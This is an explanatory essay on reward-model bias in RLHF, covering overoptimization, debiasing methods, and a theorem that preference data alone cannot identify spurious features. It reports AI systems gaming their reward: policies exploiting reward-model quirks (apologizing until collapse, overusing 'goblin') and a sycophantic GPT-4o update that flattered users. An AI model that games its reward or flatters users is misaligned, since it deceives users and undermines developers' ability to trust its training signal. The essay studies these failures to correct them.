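# Training reward models against biases nobody has named in advance

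## Learned reward models and the limits of a list of known biases

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train a second model, the one that talks to users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they like better. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a core intuition for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

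A choice between two answers doesn't include the reason for it. If thorough answers tend to win, and thorough answers also tend to be long, a reward model trained on those choices may end up rewarding length. Developers have known about length bias for years and have ways to correct for it. But a reward model can also pick up features that no one has thought to look for, and most standard fixes require developers to know which feature to correct for.

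### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, $r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, then converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the chosen answer beats the rejected one:

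$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over all pairs. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

For example, someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the chosen answer gives the right time while the rejected one gives a wrong time. If the model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and training would push much harder to correct them. If the right answer is also the longer one, the model could widen the gap to 2.0 either by recognizing the right time or by counting words, and the loss would fall to 0.13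 in both cases.

School exams have the same problem. Suppose the better essays among last year's marked scripts also happened to be in neater handwriting. Neatness is then a *spurious feature*, a property that goes with higher marks but does not make an essay better. An apprentice examiner who learns from those essays to give neat work higher marks is taking a shortcut, and the consistent tendency to do so is a *bias*. One way to check for it is to copy an essay out twice, once neatly and once in a scrawl, and have the apprentice mark both. The copies are a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. A pupil who practises handwriting instead of revising has found an *exploit*, a way to raise the mark without making the essay better. Deciding whether an essay really is better takes a *judge*, such as a senior examiner who reads a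 typed copy. For language models, the judge may be a person, a stronger model or a test that a computer can run.

### What happens when the score becomes the target

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Raising N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include a bad one the reward model overrates.

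Reinforcement learning does change the language model, which in this role goes by the name of *policy*. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, over many thousands of prompts. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drift:

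$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{policy}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the log of an answer's probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the starting model, averaged over answers that the policy writes. An answer that the policy writes twenty times as often as the starting model contributes log 20, or about 3.0. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the penalty for that answer is 0.3 points, so an exploit that adds two points of reward still gains 1.7 points after the penalty.

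How much harm this does is hard to measure with people, because they would have to grade new answers throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) avoided this problem with a simulation that uses a large reward model in place of people. The large model labels the preference pairs, and a smaller "proxy" reward model learns from those labels. The large model then scores the answers the proxy rates highest, and this score, the *gold reward*, stands in for true quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy to simulate how real human preferences are too complex for the proxy to capture in full.

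In such experiments, the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward rises, levels off and then falls. This is *reward hacking*: optimizing an imperfect reward until the true quality suffers. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In reward hacking, the policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, and Lambert attributes the failure to the measure itself. The drift penalty does not correct the measure. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty raised the proxy score the policy could reach at a given distance from its starting point, with no measurable gain in gold reward.

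More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxy reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted a curve to the best gold reward each could deliver. The curve rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in data raises the square-root term by about 40%.

The pattern also appears outside the 2022 simulations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which trained a policy on medical questions using rewards from written rubrics instead of a learned reward model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising, to 72%. With a learned reward model, the exploit can be very simple.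 *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a run in which the reward model had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

### Repairing a bias that has a name

Once developers know which feature biases a reward model, the repair is fairly mechanical. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made this repair for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

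The researchers first measured the biases. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had the language model GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature. One rewrite turned a plain remark about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature, and the two rewritten versions formed the counterfactual pair. Using two rewrites ensures that GPT-4o's own writing habits appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair. The researchers then compared how often a reward model scored the version with the feature higher, which they call *skew*, with how often people preferred that version. The target for skew is the human rate rather than zero, because people do sometimes prefer the longer answer.

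Across four open reward models, the longer version got the higher score in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. All four had learned from the same Skywork collection of preference pairs, and a sample of 2,500 of those pairs contained some of the same biases. When only one answer used list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon the figure was 54.4%. Some of these biases are slight, and the models seem to have magnified them. On the counterfactual pairs, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

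To repair the reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues selected training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature. They had GPT-4o write the feature into the rejected answer and left the chosen answer and the label unchanged. In the egg example, suppose that padding the wrong answer adds 1.5 points to its score. The gap falls from 0.8 to −0.7 and the loss rises from 0.37 to 1.10, so further training on such pairs pushes the model to stop rewarding padding.

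They also trained on a combined set of such pairs, 500 each for length, jargon and vagueness. Length skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people. Jargon skew fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, compared with 20.9% for people, and vagueness skew fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, dropped by about 0.9% on average.

That is a real improvement for 1,500 synthetic pairs, but it is uneven. The preference for jargon ended up close to the human rate, while the preference for length moved only a little over halfway there. Matching the overall rate is also easier than agreeing with people about particular answers. When the researchers trained against length alone, disagreement with the human majority fell by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there may have been no gain. Disagreement rose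 from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Those rises are also within the noise, but Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to over-correction, because the models had not been favouring these features more than people did. Over-correction is a risk with this method because every synthetic pair puts the feature in the rejected answer, which teaches a model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it.

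### Where the list runs out

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models to see what several years of such repairs had achieved. Four were at or near the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model built on a network called DeBERTa. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in either form. The DeBERTa model preferred it 49.5% of the time in the ordinary version, about chance, and 83.7% in the padded one. The newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against a preference for long answers, erred in the other direction. The Allen Institute's model preferred the correct answer 81.2%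 of the time in the ordinary version but only 56.2% in the padded one. Its developers' attempt to correct length bias had produced a model that often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

Other known biases remained. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong one. The models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

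They also found two biases that nobody had described in reward models before. The first concerns answer order. Accuracy changed with the position of the correct option in a list, and the DeBERTa model favoured the last option while the other four leaned towards the first. The second concerns style. Some reward models score an answer partly by which language model's writing it resembles. For 4,800 answers, the researchers measured how probable each one was under a particular language model, compared with a panel of others. Every reward model's scores correlated with this measure. The average correlation was weak, around 0.1, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4.

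*One Bias After Another* proposes its own repair, which needs no retraining. The method takes the reward model's internal states for answers with and without a given feature, finds the direction that separates the two averages, and subtracts that direction from the state before the model computes a score. For length, this brought the Allen Institute's model back up from 56.2% to 75.5% on padded correct answers. For sycophancy, it could do harm. On one set of mathematics questions, the same model's agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its agreement with right suggestions, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The method also needs labelled examples of the feature, so somebody must already have named it. The same is true of *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which adjusts individual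 neurons for five listed features and leaves list formatting to future work.

In ordinary answers, the familiar biases are the big ones. Length and hedging shift accuracy by tens of points, while model style accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in score ranks on average. But optimization can make a rare feature much more frequent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, and the habit spread to conversations in which the Nerdy setting was off. OpenAI found the cause with a simple comparison, but could run it only after users had complained and a researcher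 had supplied the words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. A list drawn up in advance would not have included goblins, or the extra spaces between words that one current reward model also prefers.

Naming a bias does not help if nobody tests for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update caused the model to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no deployment test tracked it. Results on the existing tests looked good, and the company launched the update, then withdrew it within days.

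The task, then, is to correct a reward model for features that nobody has written down. More preference pairs of the same kind are not enough, because such data alone provably cannot show that a feature is spurious. Some other information must replace the list of known biases.

The developer first decides what that information will be, such as a description of what should matter in an answer or a weak model whose easy successes point to shortcuts. A search then looks for answers that score high without being better, and a judge confirms them. The developer turns the confirmed exploits into training pairs, much as *RewardExplainer* (2026) does by writing the biases it discovers into rejected answers, and retrains the reward model. The developer then tests the model on families of bias kept out of training, checks that the correction has not simply moved the bias to another feature, and repeats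 the search on the corrected model until there is good reason to stop.

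## Why preference data alone cannot show which features are spurious

A developer without a list of biases cannot get one from preference comparisons alone. More data and a cleverer training method are not enough to separate the features that make an answer better from those that merely correlate with them. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that two processes can generate exactly the same data even though a different feature is spurious in each, and they gave an example small enough to check by hand.

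### One set of comparisons, two explanations

The example has two features, correctness and confident tone, and a label, which is people's choice between two answers. In every pair, one answer is correct and the other wrong, and one sounds confident and the other hesitant. The preferred answer is correct and confident with probability 0.6375, correct but hesitant with probability 0.1125, wrong but confident with probability 0.2125, and wrong and hesitant with probability 0.0375. So people preferred the correct answer 75% of the time and the confident answer 85% of the time.

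Suppose a company collected half of these pairs in spring and half in autumn, and then lost the dates. What were people responding to?

Perhaps it was correctness. In both seasons they picked the correct answer 75% of the time and slipped otherwise. Tone did not sway them, but the answer they preferred happened to be the confident one in 80% of spring pairs and 90% of autumn pairs, whether or not it was correct. That averages 85%, and multiplying gives the four probabilities:

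$$0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375, \quad 0.75 \times 0.15 = 0.1125, \quad 0.25 \times 0.85 = 0.2125, \quad 0.25 \times 0.15 = 0.0375$$

Or perhaps it was tone. In both seasons people picked the confident answer 85% of the time. Correctness did not sway them, but the answer they preferred happened to be correct in 80% of spring pairs and 70% of autumn pairs, which averages 75%:

$$0.85 \times 0.75 = 0.6375, \quad 0.15 \times 0.75 = 0.1125, \quad 0.85 \times 0.25 = 0.2125, \quad 0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$$

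The results match because only the order of the factors has changed. Only the dates would let anyone tell the explanations apart.

| Preferred answer | All pairs | By correctness: spring / autumn | By tone: spring / autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 0.6375 | 0.600 / 0.675 | 0.680 / 0.595 |
| Correct but hesitant | 0.1125 | 0.150 / 0.075 | 0.120 / 0.105 |
| Wrong but confident | 0.2125 | 0.200 / 0.225 | 0.170 / 0.255 |
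| Wrong and hesitant | 0.0375 | 0.050 / 0.025 | 0.030 / 0.045 |

In the original example, the spurious feature is added after the label, as if an editor had made most of the winning answers sound more confident. In real preference data, the tone is there before anyone chooses, so its association with winning would have some other origin. Perhaps writers who sound confident also do something else that people like. The origin doesn't affect the arithmetic, which depends only on the proportions.

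A reward model that sees these two features and trains on the pooled pairs will learn to give ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10 points, for correctness and ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73 points, for a confident tone. Ten million more pairs would not change either number. The model will therefore score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one and predict that people prefer the wrong one 65% of the time. This prediction matches the data exactly. But if people were choosing by correctness, the model has a large bias towards confident answers, and a policy trained against it can gain 1.73 points by sounding sure.

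*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated robot tasks in which the number of preference comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000. Two methods that learned from preferences without written reasons improved slightly and then plateaued. The paper attributes the plateau to the extra pairs reinforcing the models' reliance on spurious features.

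### The general theorem

The two-feature example illustrates a general problem. Lin and colleagues consider any dataset of inputs and labels pooled from several *environments*, meaning parts of the data collected under different conditions, with no record of which example came from where. They assume that some features, which they call invariant, cause the label, with independent noise added, and that other features are spurious. The learner sees a mixture of the two kinds that loses no information. Their theorem shows that, as long as the spurious features and the label have a joint distribution, a rival explanation generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but its "invariant" features include at least one that was spurious in the original.

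The proof is the swap from the example, done in general. Write $c$ for the genuine feature, $t$ for the spurious one and $y$ for the label. Any joint distribution can be factored in either order:

$$P(c,t,y) = P(c)\,P(y \mid c)\,P(t \mid c,y) = P(t)\,P(y \mid t)\,P(c \mid t,y)$$

Read from left to right, the middle expression describes generating data by drawing the genuine feature, letting it produce the label, and then adding the spurious feature. The expression on the right describes a process that starts from the spurious feature but yields the same data. When there are several genuine features, the proof swaps only one of them.

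The theorem concerns the distribution itself, so it holds for any sample size and any network. It does not make the two explanations equally plausible. Any learner picks up some features more readily than others, a tendency called *inductive bias*. This bias may well be right for a particular dataset, but the comparisons alone are not enough to confirm that.

The theorem of Lin and colleagues counts a feature as genuine if it causes the label, but a developer wants the reward model to rely on features that make the answer better. If annotators choose answers for their confident tone, then tone causes the label. Even with the lost dates, a method that perfectly recovers the causes of labels will then produce a reward model that favors confident answers.

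### The same swap on coloured digits

Lin and colleagues tested existing methods on images. CMNIST, a standard benchmark, contains handwritten zeros and ones in red or green. The label follows the digit's shape 75% of the time, and colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training environment and 90% of the other. They also built a reversed version, MCOLOR, in which the label follows colour 85% of the time and shape is the spurious feature, agreeing with the label in 80% of one training environment and 70% of the other. At test time they cut the spurious feature's agreement with the label to 10%, so that a model relying on it would fail badly.

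One method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), uses the environment labels to look for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. A feature whose relation to the label changes between environments would need a different classifier in each, so training penalizes its use. In the example where correctness is the cause, the best weight on tone would be 1.39 for the spring pairs and 2.20 for the autumn pairs, while the best weight on correctness would be 1.10 for both.

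| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST, shape genuine | MCOLOR, colour genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the genuine feature only | not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

LfF ("learning from failure") gives extra weight to training examples that a biased model gets wrong. EIIL ("environment inference for invariant learning") first trains an ordinary model, then uses it to guess how to divide the data into environments. Only IRM performs well on both datasets. LfF and EIIL each do acceptably on one and badly on the other, because EIIL relies on shape in both cases, while LfF, like ordinary training, relies mostly on colour.

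On CMNIST alone, EIIL slightly outperforms IRM. A developer who had tested only there would have concluded that environment labels are unnecessary, but that conclusion would have depended on the benchmark's designers having happened to choose colour as the nuisance. The same concern applies to any debiasing method for reward models that is tested only on length and flattery.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, try to get round the theorem with weaker assumptions. They work on graphs, such as diagrams of molecules, and first prove another impossibility result. They then assume that the spurious feature's relation to the label varies between environments, and that the spurious and genuine features are never equally closely related to the label. They write that the second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues'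 counterexample.

The two assumptions don't settle which feature is spurious, because both explanations satisfy them and produce identical pooled data. If people choose by correctness, correctness matches the label 75% of the time in both seasons, while tone matches it 80% of the time in one season and 90% in the other. If people choose by tone, tone matches the label 85% of the time in both seasons, while correctness matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Under either explanation, tone predicts the label better than correctness does in both seasons.

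The method of Chen and colleagues breaks the tie with a further condition. It splits the data by whether an assistant model's predictions are right, and the theorem requires the spurious feature to behave differently in the two groups. Suppose the assistant predicts by tone, the stronger feature. It is right on the pairs that the confident answer won and wrong on the pairs that the hesitant answer won. The preferred answer is correct in 75% of each group (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so correctness looks stable and tone does not. The method would therefore keep correctness, which is the right choice if people were choosing by correctness but the wrong one if they were choosing by tone.

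### A proof that seems to point the other way

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to contradict the claim that preference data alone cannot show which features are spurious. It treats the text of an answer as reflecting hidden features, some genuine and some spurious. One theorem assumes the developer has a *surrogate*, an observed stand-in for the spurious feature such as a word count, which amounts to a list of known biases with one entry. Another theorem shows that the genuine features can be recovered without a surrogate, up to a reversible re-encoding.

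The second theorem and its corollary rest on these assumptions:

- Each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden features, plus independent noise.
- The distribution of a labeler's rewards pins down the parameters behind it.
- The hidden features vary enough across answers that they do not all lie in a smaller space.
- The labelers differ enough that their weightings span every feature, which takes at least as many distinct weightings as there are features.
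- Among labelers who use the same features, the weights do not line up so as to cancel each other out.
- Every labeler relies on every genuine feature.
- No spurious feature influences every labeler.

Most of these are standard regularity conditions. The result depends mainly on the last one and on having a record of who gave each reward. In Lin and colleagues' terms, every labeler is an environment. Suppose Ann responds to correctness and tone, and Ben to correctness and length. They share only correctness, and the theorem shows that this shared feature can be identified with enough such labelers. If the labels are pooled without names, the guarantee no longer holds, so the two results are consistent. The 2025 theorem needs no list of biases because it assumes that biases vary from person to person while everyone responds to quality.

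The method assumes that all labelers share the genuine features and don't all share the spurious ones. Ng and colleagues concede that a spurious feature that every labeler used would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. Flattery and confidence are plausible examples, since many people like them. The assumption about genuine features is fragile too, because a single labeler who never checks the mathematics would remove correctness from the shared set. The theorem also assumes that each labeler's reward is observed as a number, whereas preference data record only choices. The estimator in its proof is constrained by the true number of features that each labeler uses and the true number that all labelers share.

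The experiments do not test this case, because all of them supply a surrogate. On synthetic data, the recovered features matched the true ones with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. On text, the researchers planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." so that it accompanied correct answers in training, then varied how often it did so in testing. Their reward model's worst accuracy across those tests was 0.63, against 0.47 for an ordinary model and 0.49 for random scores. In a similar test on shoe reviews, where mentions of colour accompanied praise and mentions of size accompanied complaints, the worst accuracy was 0.60, against 0.31 for the ordinary model. These gains are real, but they start from a low base, and the method was given information about the bias in advance.

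In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method that they say needs no list of biases, and they report better results. The method splits a reward model's internal state into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. Training adjusts the split until a second scoring head cannot predict people's choices from the non-causal part. To test the result, they changed only the final answer in solutions to mathematics problems. When a correct answer became wrong, their model's score fell in 86.1% of cases, against 65.0% for a standard reward model. When a wrong answer became correct, it rose in 86.6% of cases, against 63.7%.

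Yang and colleagues also give a theorem that the causal part is identifiable. It assumes several environments that alter only the spurious features, and a learned representation that stays the same across them. The training procedure uses preference pairs without environment labels, so the theorem does not apply to the model they trained. The procedure also removes from the non-causal part whatever predicts people's choices. In the example with correctness and tone, tone predicts those choices better than correctness does, so the procedure removes tone from the non-causal part, where it belongs. Nothing in the training objective would keep tone out of the causal part. The improvement on edited answers is useful, but it has to come from some inductive bias in the architecture or the training. Testing whether the model responds to correctness also does not reveal which unnamed features it responds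 to.

### Information that can break the tie

Identifying spurious features requires information from outside the pooled comparisons. Four kinds of information could work, and each replaces the list of biases with an assumption that can be false.

The easiest extra information to get is a record of where each comparison came from, which developers may already have. If the data has environment labels, a method can use those. If not, it may be able to infer the environments from a *side variable*, such as the date, the annotator's identity or the source of the prompt. Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary for their method of doing this. First, once the genuine features are known, the side variable must carry no further information about the preference label. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some way to divide the data by the side variable so that the feature's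 relation to the preference label differs between the groups.

They tested both conditions on synthetic data in which the spurious relation changed along one coordinate but not along a second. The method's worst test accuracy was 77.2% when it used the first coordinate as its side variable and 16.8% when it used the second. Without a side variable, it divided the data using only the inputs and labels and reached 58.9%, which is consistent with their proof that such a division breaks the first condition. They also tested the method on photographs of faces, where the task was to detect smiles and the spurious feature was gender. With one side variable, the worst accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ordinary training. With seven, including youth and eyeglasses, it rose to 67.3%. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

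Variation between environments matters more than the number of labels. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this variation with a quantity $\gamma$, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature. When $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the genuine features. When it is above zero, the data required in one class of problems grow as $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the amount of data needed. A large gap in tone also does not help expose a bias towards length. Twenty batches of comparisons from the same annotators under the same instructions could easily be less useful than two from different countries.

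*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds the subtler requirement that spurious features must not be able to compensate exactly for a genuine feature the model leaves out. If tone and length together could replace correctness equally well in every environment, a model could drop correctness and still look stable. Zhou and colleagues construct cases, with as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds the genuine feature from a moderate amount of data but no fast algorithm can, assuming a certain search problem is hard. These are worst cases built for the proof, so they are weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

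With preference data, the assumption behind environment labels can fail in two opposite ways. A bias may be the same in every environment, in which case no division of the data exposes it. What people rightly want may also differ between environments. For example, programmers may prefer a bare command and beginners an explanation, and a method that keeps only stable features would then discard helpfulness along with the bias. Using annotator identities as environment labels is open to both problems. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists differences in people's preferences and confounding by user-specific factors among the persistent difficulties of learning from such data.

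Another way to decide which features are spurious is to assume that they are easier to learn than genuine ones. A developer can then treat whatever a weak model learns quickly as suspect, without needing environment labels. The assumption is often reasonable, since counting words is easier than checking a proof. But it is false when the genuine feature is the easier one, as colour is in MCOLOR, where LfF scored below ordinary training. In preference data, an answer in the wrong language or a blunt refusal of a harmless request is both easy to spot and bad. A method that distrusts easy features would train the reward model to give these flaws less weight.

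A developer can also describe what makes an answer good and leave the spurious features unnamed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) justifies this formally under two assumptions. The first is that true quality depends only on the causal attributes, through a formula with few terms. This fails if the description leaves out a feature that people had good reason to value, because the reward model will then learn to ignore it. The second is that no causal attribute affects a spurious one. This looks doubtful for length, because an answer's length depends partly on how thorough it is.

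Annotators can also provide descriptions for each comparison by writing down the reasons for their choices. Collecting reasons for every pair is expensive, so *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* also tests its method with reasons for only 25% or 50% of the pairs. With reasons, the method kept improving as comparisons were added, while methods without them had stalled. This relies on people knowing why they chose an answer, and someone persuaded by a confident tone will probably write that the answer was accurate.

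The last kind of information is a judge's choice between answers written as a test. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advocate such targeted interventions because observational data has inherent limits. In the example, even ten million ordinary pairs could not show whether people were choosing by correctness or by tone. To find out, the developer would take 100 pairs, rewrite the answers so that both sound equally confident, and ask people to choose again. The correct answer would still win about 75 times if people had been choosing by correctness, but only about 50 times if they had been choosing by tone.

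Asking the same annotators, however, shows only what influences their preferences. To learn whether a confident tone makes an answer better, the developer needs a judge who can check the facts, and has to assume that this judge does not make the annotators' mistakes. That assumption is false when the judge is a language model that also favours confident answers, or a person who cannot follow the mathematics. The judge can also evaluate only the answers it receives. In this example, somebody had already thought of making the answers equally confident, but for a feature that nobody has thought of, a search must first find answers that reveal its effect.

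## Describing what should matter instead of listing what should not

A developer who adopts a general rule about what should affect a score doesn't need to list biases or search for them. One rule is that a good answer is good for its own prompt, so anything that raises an answer's score regardless of the prompt is an artifact. Another is that quality consists of attributes that a capable language model can name. A third is that rewording an answer should not change whether it beats another answer. Developers can turn each rule into training data or training weights, but each misses some biases.

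### Treating whatever ignores the prompt as an artifact

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), short for "robust reward model", applied the rule about prompts by shuffling answers between questions. The method combines each preference pair with two others picked at random. Suppose the egg question's pair is combined with a pair about train tickets and a pair about grammar. The six answers make 15 possible pairs under the egg question. The original pair keeps its label. Eight pairs match an egg answer with an answer about trains or grammar, and the method labels the egg answer as better, even if it lost in the original pair. In the other six, neither answer is about eggs, and the method labels the pair a tie.

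The labels for the 14 new pairs come from a causal graph, not from a judge. In the graph, both how well each answer serves the prompt and artifacts that depend on the answers alone could influence a preference. Ordinary pairs cannot always separate these two influences, in line with the impossibility theorem. Shuffling changes one while holding the other fixed. If two answers are paired with an unrelated prompt, their formatting stays the same but neither serves the prompt, so neither should be preferred. If an answer about eggs is compared with a series of irrelevant answers to its own prompt, the artifacts vary but the egg answer should still be preferred each time. This assumes that even a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own prompt.

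The shuffling also balances features that nobody has named. In the eight mixed pairs, chosen and rejected answers win equally often and lose equally often, so bold type is, on average, as common among the winners as among the losers. The same is true of any other feature that depends only on the answer, such as whether it contains the word "goblin".

Liu, Xiong and colleagues started with about 700,000 preference pairs. They took a random half of the new pairs and discarded those that an ordinary reward model predicted to within 0.2 of the label, which left 2.4 million pairs in all. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It improved most on difficult chat questions, from 51.5% to 65.6%, but fell on reasoning, from 94.6% to 90.6%.

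They also used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers per prompt, then trained a policy on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require reinforcement learning. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM. A policy trained with ODIN, a method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3%, so most of the gain could have come from fixing one well-known bias. Without the ties, the win rate was 51.7%, so they contributed little. To test another artifact, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen answers. RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to select answers with that phrase.

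A reward model can satisfy every new label and still keep its bias, so these results carry a weaker guarantee than Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest when they state that the augmented data remove the causal link from artifacts to preferences. The original pairs also remain in the training set. Suppose a model gives on-topic answers 10 points, plus 1.73 if they sound confident, and gives all other answers zero. On-topic answers always beat off-topic ones, and two off-topic answers always tie, as the new labels require. But a confident on-topic answer about eggs still scores 1.73 points higher than an unconfident one.

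RRM's success therefore depends on the network's inductive bias. A network presumably learns a bonus for bold type in all answers more easily than a bonus for bold type only in relevant answers, and the new pairs penalize the bonus that applies to all answers.

This approach misses biases that depend on the prompt. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) illustrates one with training data in which the chosen answers mostly agree with the user. If a user suggests boiling an egg for 40 minutes, an answer that endorses 40 minutes is sycophantic only under that prompt. When the pair is moved to a question about trains, the answer no longer agrees with anything the user said, so a sycophantic reward model would already predict a tie. Under the original prompt, the answer is preferred to every irrelevant one, and the sycophantic model predicts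 that too. The 14 new pairs therefore provide no training signal against the bias.

The rule can also discard real quality, because whether a historical statement is false or code is broken doesn't depend on the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning accuracy fell because artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. Another possible reason is that a derivation's correctness depends partly on the answer alone, and RRM counts properties of the answer alone as artifacts.

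RRM requires almost nothing from the user: no rewriting model, no new judgments and no description of quality beyond relevance to the prompt. Training does take more compute, because the dataset is larger. RRM is a sensible baseline, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found it effective as one. A more recent method, from *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* by Lu, Yang and colleagues, treats relevance as a matter of degree. It trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the answer and uses the decoder's error to regularize the reward model. An answer that repeats the user's mistake may also make the prompt easy to recover, so this method could share RRM's blind spot.

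### Letting a language model list the attributes of a good answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* starts from a fuller description of quality. Its method, Crome, gives a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) a question with its chosen and rejected answers and asks for five attributes that matter in answering that question. When a user asked for a table of two possible causes of global warming, the model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format mattered here because the user had asked for a table, though it is often treated as a spurious feature. Unlike a fixed list of biases, a list written for each prompt can distinguish these cases.

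Crome keeps the original pairs and adds three kinds of new ones:

- Gemini improves the rejected answer on one attribute, and the improved version wins against the original.
- Gemini degrades the chosen answer on one attribute, and the original wins. To make the global-warming answer less accurate, it replaced the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with one that they make the sky brighter.
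- Two answers to one question appear under an unrelated question, and the pair counts as a tie. In one case, two answers about a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about data cables.

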